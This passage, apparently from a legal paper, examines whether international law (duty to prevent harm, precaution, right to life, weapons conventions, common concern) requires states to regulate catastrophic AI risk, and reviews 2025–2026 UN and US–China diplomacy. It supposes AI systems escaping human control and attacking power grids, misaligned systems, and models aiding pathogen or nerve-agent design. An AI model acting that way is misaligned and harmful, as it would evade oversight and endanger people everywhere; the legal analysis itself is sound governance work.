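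A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen resembles a weapon someone chooses to use. The articles would apply to a laboratory growing the pathogen, but the duty would then fall on the laboratory's host country, not the country where the company trained the model. A system that escaped and shut down another country's power grid would be more like an accidental explosion, since no human decided to cause the harm. Even so, the harm would come from what the software did, not from any physical property of the computers.

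The International Law Commission's June 2001 draft also required the harm to follow "in response to a natural law", with no "intervening policy decision". The final commentary omits both phrases, so A loses two convenient arguments. But the Commission kept the requirement of a physical quality, so most harm done through software probably falls outside the articles.

Customary law may reach further. The Commission chose the limit to keep its project manageable and did not claim that custom stopped there. The *Corfu Channel* duty not to let others misuse one's territory arose from Albania's failure to warn British warships about mines in its waters, rather than from pollution.

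Many lawyers apply that duty to hacking. The second *Tallinn Manual* (2017), an international expert group's study of the law on cyber operations, says a state must exercise due diligence to stop anyone from using its territory for operations that seriously harm other states. Governments disagree about whether this is binding law. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan accept such a duty, while the United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that a specific rule for cyberspace exists yet.

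Even if the duty exists, it may apply too late. The *Tallinn Manual* would require a state to stop an operation it knows about, but it rejects a general duty to take precautions against future ones. When foreign AI agents entered Australia's Medicare portal, the rule would have required the country they came from to act once it knew, but it would not clearly oblige state A to do anything about a model that does not exist yet.

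The environmental version of the duty applies earlier but covers a narrower range of harm. Brunnée and Schrijver point out that in 1996 the International Court of Justice described the environment as including "the very health of human beings". A lawyer could use that phrase to argue that the duty covers an engineered pandemic. An attack on banks or power grids would be much harder to include, because Brunnée and Schrijver take "environment" to mean water, air, land and living things.

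### Precaution

Druzin and colleagues instead start from the precautionary principle to argue that states already have a duty to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. Under the best-known version of the principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, states may not postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage just because the science is uncertain. AI researchers disagree about whether the threat of extinction is real, and Druzin and colleagues argue that states developed the principle for exactly this kind of uncertainty.

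The paper next extends precaution beyond the environment. States have already applied it to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and human life and health were among the original reasons for protecting the environment. The paper then argues that precaution can require states to act as well as permit them to. Its best evidence is a 2011 opinion on seabed mining by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which said that a state fails to meet its duty of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

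Opponents of AI regulation object to the whole approach. Druzin and colleagues cite John McGinnis, an American lawyer, who argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are certain and the existential danger is not. They also cite Cass Sunstein's complaint that a strong precautionary principle would forbid regulation as well as inaction, since slowing AI down might, for example, delay new medicines. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself favours a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good answer to people who want no regulation, but it does not settle whether A should delay the training run or only require better security.

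The legal status of precaution is a bigger difficulty. The authors call it a general principle of international law, but their footnotes cite considerable evidence against this. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. Even the 2011 seabed opinion described only a trend towards making precaution customary. Several of the authors' strongest examples of a binding duty outside environmental law come from the European Union's courts, which were applying EU law.

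In 2025, the International Court of Justice used precaution as a guiding principle, which strengthens the case that precaution is part of international law. But a guiding principle only helps to interpret existing duties, and the Court was applying it to the environment.

Precaution may be useful even if it is not a separate duty. The International Law Commission wrote that preventing harm may require measures "by way of abundant caution", even without full scientific certainty. On this view, A could not excuse itself by pointing out that experts disagree. But this applies only if A owes a duty of prevention, which brings back the uncertainty about software.

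Precaution can also protect a state that has chosen to act. In a dispute over French restrictions on asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted in 2001 that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. If A challenged B's ban on products containing a model made by A's company, B could use the same argument to show that it had a genuine reason for concern, though it would still have to meet the other conditions of the trade exceptions. Using precaution this way is safer than claiming that it obliges A to regulate.

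### The right to life

The second half of the argument treats precaution as a human rights duty. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life, which Druzin and colleagues also consider customary law. The right binds states, not companies, but it requires states to protect people from private companies and even natural disasters, as well as to refrain from killing them. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where a methane explosion killed 39 people, and to mudslides in the Russian Caucasus.

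The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and accepts that a state may breach the right to life even if nobody dies. A government must assess dangerous activities, then license and supervise them. It must also investigate deaths and provide remedies. For AI, this could mean a licensing system much like the one in the 2001 articles, though Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others. They also see a practical advantage in using human rights law, because courts and committees already exist to hear complaints.

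How definite the danger must be is less clear than they suggest. They cite a complaint against Australia by residents of low-lying islands, in which the Committee considered the effects of rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. But the Committee did not find a breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. In 1997 the European Court ruled against neighbours of a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown that its operation put them in specific and imminent danger. That case concerned access to a court, not the right to life, but A could make the same argument about a model that nobody has trained yet. The four states could answer that there might be no time to protect anyone once the model had escaped.

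The other weak point is whether the right applies beyond a state's borders. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which said that states can be responsible when activities on their territory cause significant damage to people abroad. They conclude that the principle "clearly" covers AI. But neither of the leading AI powers has clearly accepted the principle. The United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, which the opinion interprets. It has ratified the covenant, but maintains that it owes the covenant's duties only to people on its own territory. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

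The European Court of Human Rights has also refused to extend the duty in this way. Six young people from Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of 32 other countries as well as their own. In April 2024 the court held that they were outside the other countries' jurisdiction, even though the emissions affected them. Someone abroad who feared harm from an AI system trained in Europe would probably face the same obstacle.

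This matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters. An AI system that could kill everyone could kill everyone in A, so A would owe its own residents the same protection foreigners were asking for. The Human Rights Committee also holds that every party to the covenant has a legal interest in whether the others meet their obligations under it. If A were a party, B could complain that A was failing to protect A's own people. The argument fails when the danger falls mainly on people outside A, for instance if A had a vaccine against a pathogen that its company's model had helped to create.

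### The weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are the firmest of these rules but also the narrowest. Almost every state has joined them, including the United States and China.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans parties from ever developing, producing or keeping biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies equally to pathogens designed with AI. Article IV requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent such work on its territory and anywhere else under its control. A government that knowingly let people in its country use an AI model to build such a pathogen would be in breach.

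The convention is less clear about help that crosses a border. If the model runs in A and its user is growing the pathogen in C, C must stop the work. Article III forbids A to help any "State, group of States or international organizations" acquire biological weapons, but that list does not mention individuals. The article also forbids A to transfer the agents or equipment to any recipient, but a set of instructions may be neither. B could argue that "necessary measures" under Article IV include testing models for this kind of help before their release. That reading is sensible today, though the states that wrote the convention had nothing like it in mind.

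The chemical convention closes part of this gap. Its parties may not assist "anyone" in making chemical weapons, and they must impose the same ban on people and companies in their territory. The ban would apply to a developer that knowingly helped a customer make nerve gas. It is doubtful that it applies to a developer whose general-purpose model gives the same help without the developer's knowledge, because "assist" ordinarily implies some awareness of what the other person is doing.

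Designing a weapon on a computer can be hard to distinguish from legitimate research. In 2022, scientists at a small American company reported that their drug-discovery software had proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They ran the experiment to warn of the danger and made none of the chemicals. Both conventions judge such work largely by its purpose, which an inspector cannot determine from a list of molecules.

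The conventions also differ in how they check compliance. The chemical convention has an international organisation with inspectors, and any party may ask for a surprise inspection of another, though none ever has. The biological convention has no inspectors, because talks on verification collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A party may complain to the UN Security Council, but when Russia did so in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, the Council declined to investigate.

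Neither convention deals with an AI system that escapes human control. If such a system made a pathogen by itself, the countries involved would have to stop it, but the conventions do not oblige any state to prevent the escape.

### What common concern could add

| Rule and source | Who owes the duty | To whom | What it requires | Main gap for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of harm (custom) | Every state | States that may suffer harm; for the climate, all states | Due diligence, including notice and regulation of companies | May not cover harm done through software |
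| Precaution (treaties; wider status disputed) | Parties to the treaties, perhaps every state | Depends on the duty it helps to interpret | Action despite scientific uncertainty | Probably not a separate duty |
| Right to life (treaties and custom) | Every state, under treaty or custom | People in its territory, perhaps people abroad; treaty parties have a legal interest | Regulation of foreseeable threats to life | Reach across borders |
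| Weapons conventions (treaties) | The parties | The other parties | A ban on biological and chemical weapons, also for private persons | Loss of control; unwitting help from a model |
| Common concern (mainly preambles) | No one, by itself | No one, by itself | Help in interpreting other duties | States have not recognised AI as one |

Unlike common concern, the other rules already impose duties or, in the case of precaution, can make an existing duty stricter. A government that wanted to take legal action against A next month would do better to rely on prevention, or on the weapons conventions if the danger was a pathogen.

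Common concern could help decide which states may object before any harm has happened. The 2001 articles give rights to notice and consultation only to states "likely to be affected". Any state could claim to be one if an AI system threatened to kill everyone. It would be harder to say in advance which states were at risk from a model that made it slightly easier for small groups everywhere to build a pathogen. If states had recognised that danger as a common concern, B could rely on an interest that A had already acknowledged, without having to show that B itself was a probable victim.

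Brunnée and Schrijver show that this is a gap in the law. In 2023 they treated the question of who may invoke the duty to prevent harm in areas that belong to no state as key and unsettled. In 2025 the International Court of Justice answered that question for the climate by relying on states' common interest in the atmosphere. A court could reason the same way about AI without the label of common concern, but it would find it harder to identify a common interest that states had never expressed.

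Common concern could also be a reason to read the other rules together. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account other relevant rules that apply between the parties. The duty to take "necessary measures" in the biological convention could then be read to include the standard of care from the law of prevention, along with the idea that governments should not wait for certainty before acting. A state with leading AI developers would then have to make them test, before releasing a model, whether it can help users with pathogens. Lawyers can already make this argument, but a court might accept it more readily if governments had said they saw the rules as parts of a response to one shared danger.

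Recognizing the escape of an AI system as a common concern of humankind might also help to bring software within the duty of prevention. Governments that had recognized this would find it hard to argue that their duty to protect other countries covered only smoke and polluted water. But the biological convention could not be read to cover an escaped system that attacked power grids, and recognition would not make China a party to the covenant on civil and political rights.

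## What does the doubt about its legal force change for AI?

How much common concern could add to the older rules depends on its legal force, which lawyers dispute. Some see it only as a phrase for preambles, while Cottier wants it to create duties that states would have to enforce against each other. A government that wants to use the principle for AI cannot wait for lawyers to agree, so it needs to know what it could do with the principle at each level of force and which level it could defend today.

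### From label to enforceable duty

As a political label, common concern can help governments put a problem on the agenda and justify new institutions, as it did for the climate in 1988. Governments need less of that help with AI, because the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI in August 2025 without using the label. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the European Union was pleased members had reached consensus on both.

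The label could still help answer an objection that the United States raised six months later. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the United States called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to return to its core missions, naming international peace and security first. If governments called the danger of mass death from AI a common concern, they could argue that the danger falls within that mission.

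The principle can aid interpretation only if there is a text to interpret. If states recognised the danger in the preamble of an AI treaty, courts would read the treaty's articles in light of that preamble. A General Assembly resolution would have less effect on an older treaty such as the Biological Weapons Convention. In the whaling case of 2014, Australia relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission to interpret the whaling convention. The International Court of Justice refused to treat them as an agreed interpretation, because many had passed without the support of all parties, and in particular without Japan's. A state that voted against a resolution on AI could similarly argue that the resolution had not changed its obligations under the weapons conventions.

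If common concern is a general principle of law, it could support a duty to cooperate even between states that have signed no agreement on AI. State B could demand that state A answer its letter, negotiate seriously and share test results. States already have looser duties to cooperate, but these are weakest in science and technology, so the main gain would be that A could no longer treat AI as a matter of science and technology.

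If common concern were customary law and states owed its duties to all other states, any state could invoke A's breach and demand that A stop the training. B would also have a better argument for countermeasures. Only under these conditions would the duties Cottier describes have the legal force he wants.

For AI risk, the evidence supports common concern only as a political label that governments could still adopt. States have not called AI risk a common concern, so courts have no text to interpret and there is no state practice that could have become customary law.

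### What governments had accepted by late November 2026

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyers Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns searched the delegations' statements for a shared understanding of the problem. They did not find one in human rights, which the European Union, Australia and Uruguay invoked but the Group of 77 and China did not mention. Many delegations wanted some coordination of rules but said very little about where states could ensure that AI does not threaten peace or security. The recurring theme was access to the technology.

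Similarly, in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to a UN press release, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026). This is discouraging for common concern, which begins with states recognising a danger as their shared problem.

The consensus of August 2025 did not last either. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate said her country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence (AP, 2026).

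In November a second vote was much closer. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions and reports objections from the United States and the European Union. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and lists Brazil, India and China among the supporters. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

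The close result is weak evidence of how states would vote on catastrophic risk. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft opposes a few countries and companies monopolising AI, calls for wider access for developing nations and does not cover military uses. Governments that voted against it may have objected to those terms, or to the sponsor, without opposing UN work on AI.

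The United States and China have been more willing to talk to each other. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said future talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to private groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both amount to catastrophic risks. In November he said the two governments expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports.

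The incident channel was still mostly a plan. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would trigger a warning or what each side would reveal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

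Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump conceded the technology had some bad elements that needed careful handling. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

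These talks are the kind of cooperation that Cottier's principle calls for, but only two states take part. If an American model escaped, the United States might warn China. It has not promised to warn Australia, although foreign AI agents have already entered an Australian government portal.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord in September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, it is weak evidence that the United States accepts a legal duty to regulate these companies.

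The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned with human rights, has gone further with a treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas call it a significant achievement but criticise its exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence and activities before deployment. A's training run would fall under at least two of these exceptions, since a private company is carrying it out and has not yet deployed the model. Other states can join only with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

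The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but by late November they had announced none. The campaign calls red lines the lowest common denominator on which rivals can agree, and two of its examples show that some agreement exists. The United States and China accept that AI should not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and all UNESCO members have rejected the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. However, both are political commitments with no enforcement mechanism.

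### What an uncertain principle costs, and what it offers

If B accused A of breaking a treaty, A would have to defend its conduct, but if B relied on common concern, A could deny that the duty exists. The two governments might still be arguing about that when the training run ended.

Even if B were right that a customary duty was forming, A might escape it as a persistent objector. In the 1951 *Fisheries* case, the United Kingdom argued that custom allowed Norway to enclose only bays up to ten miles wide. The International Court of Justice found no such general rule. It added that the rule would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to its coast.

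The United States has been building a similar record on AI, from its rejection of global governance in September 2025 to Trump's speech in Shenzhen. These statements oppose international control of AI but do not deny that a government must stop its companies from causing a catastrophe abroad, so they may not cover the duty that matters most. American diplomats could easily add that denial, though, and a rule that exempted the United States would leave out many of the leading developers. No state can use this defence against a customary rule that already exists, which is another reason for B to rely on the duty to prevent harm.

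A duty owed to all states does not give any court the power to hear a case about it. Portugal sued Australia for making a treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied. In 1995 the International Court of Justice agreed that the right of peoples to self-determination applies erga omnes (toward all states). It still refused to decide the case, because it would have had to rule on the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction.

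The Marshall Islands met the same obstacle in a case closer to AI. In 2014 it brought claims at the International Court of Justice against nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not consent to it for this case. In 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. A small country that sued the main AI powers could expect similar problems with jurisdiction.

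Governments might also treat recognition as a substitute for action. A government could vote for a declaration on AI risk, present the vote as progress and do nothing to regulate its AI companies. Villalobos and Maas warn of "empty institutions", a term from research on environmental politics for bodies that achieve little. They also cite research suggesting that the climate convention's lack of concrete obligations partly caused the delay in cutting emissions.

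However, recognition requires very little of governments. They can disagree about whether a model is likely to escape, how to measure dangerous capabilities and who should inspect the data centres, and still acknowledge that the danger concerns them all. They would have to settle most of these points before signing a treaty with inspections. Vagueness also made common concern acceptable to governments in 1988.

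In Shenzhen, the United States took the position that AI has dangers but nobody may regulate it globally. That position is compatible with such a declaration, which would regulate nothing. But the same government voted against appointing a scientific panel that has no power over anyone, so vague wording may not be enough to win its support this time.

### Routes to firmer ground

States could give the principle, or the duties it is supposed to support, a firmer legal basis in several ways.

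| Route | Who must agree | How long precedents took |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of members voting, or two-thirds for recommendations on peace and security | Climate: proposed and adopted in 1988 |
| Framework convention with protocols | Each state that joins | Climate convention: negotiations opened in 1990, in force in 1994; first protocol in force in 2005 |
| Treaty with thresholds and verification | Each state that joins, in practice including the leading AI powers | Chemical weapons: work began in 1980, in force in 1997 |
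| International Law Commission project | The Commission, with comments from governments | Atmosphere: 2013 to 2021 |
| Advisory opinion | A majority of the General Assembly, then the court | Nuclear weapons: 19 months; climate: 28 months |

A General Assembly resolution would be the quickest option, but its legal value depends on who supports it. The Assembly had declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal in a series of resolutions, several of them with many votes against and many abstentions. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice took these resolutions as a sign of deep concern, but not as enough evidence that states accepted the ban as law. A resolution on AI that passed by 79 votes to 57 would have the same weakness.

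The resolution's sponsors would therefore do better to seek consensus on a short text about the danger and leave technology sharing for another resolution. Even that consensus would be hard to reach. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, called agreement among all 193 members "almost impossible". *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that she also argued that countries acting together could shape AI governance before a global framework existed, as coalitions had done on climate change. A group of states could start using the phrase "common concern of humankind" in the same way, though they could not speak for humankind until many others had joined them.

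A framework convention could name catastrophic AI risk as a common concern in its preamble. States use this kind of treaty to set objectives, accept broad commitments and create institutions such as a regular conference of the parties. They leave the details to later agreements called protocols.

Villalobos and Maas argue for a framework convention on AI on grounds that do not depend on the phrase "common concern". They fear that without one, the United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on model safety while a group led by China concludes another on sharing benefits. A framework convention could cover both subjects, and it would let governments postpone detailed rules until they understood the technology better. A single detailed treaty could lock in early mistakes for decades, because treaties with many parties are hard to amend.

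The main danger of leaving the details to later protocols is delay. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The two main protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol is the exception, entering into force only four months after the ozone convention. Villalobos and Maas cite the German lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that needing a framework convention is a sign of political stalemate, so negotiations on the protocols will also be slow.

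They propose a hybrid to shorten the wait. The convention would contain detailed duties where states already agree and general commitments elsewhere. It would list the protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could reserve access to markets or some benefits of AI for states that comply. One possible detailed duty they mention is a ban on highly advanced systems that people could easily misuse or that might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

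That ban looks out of reach for now. In November 2026 the United States and China visibly agreed on little more than warning each other of serious incidents and keeping humans in charge of military decisions. A hybrid convention could start by requiring parties to send incident reports to everyone. B, C, D and E would then at least hear about the failed tests in A without relying on rumours.

A treaty with capability thresholds and inspections would make common concern legally unnecessary, because its parties would owe each other defined duties. It would also be the hardest to obtain. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must normally approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. A few governments can also keep a treaty from taking effect for all the others. States adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44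 named countries have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not.

Negotiators could let an AI treaty enter into force with fewer ratifications, but a treaty without the United States or China would leave much of the danger uncovered. States can act quickly when the main producers want a treaty, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, which entered into force less than 16 months after its adoption. Neither the United States nor China has yet shown that it wants a treaty on AI.

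The International Law Commission could study the question without waiting for any state to ratify anything, and The Elders want it to draft a treaty for an AI safety agency. The Commission's work on the atmosphere took eight years, which was quick compared with the more than four decades it spent on state responsibility. Companies would train many generations of models even in eight years. The Commission's members would probably also need strong new evidence before giving common concern more legal effect than the Commission did in 2021.

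Only an advisory opinion could give a majority of states an authoritative statement of the law within a few years, even if the leading AI powers objected. The Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the court whether states may ever threaten or use nuclear weapons, a result much like the one on Russia's AI draft. The court could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence. It did find unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but the nuclear powers have kept their weapons for the thirty years since.

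For AI, the wording of the question would matter more than the label "common concern". The Assembly could ask what existing law requires a state to do to prevent advanced AI on its territory from seriously harming other countries. The court would probably then have to consider whether the duty of prevention covers harm done through software. If it clearly said yes, that would help B more than any declaration of common concern, but if it clearly said no, B would lose its best current argument.
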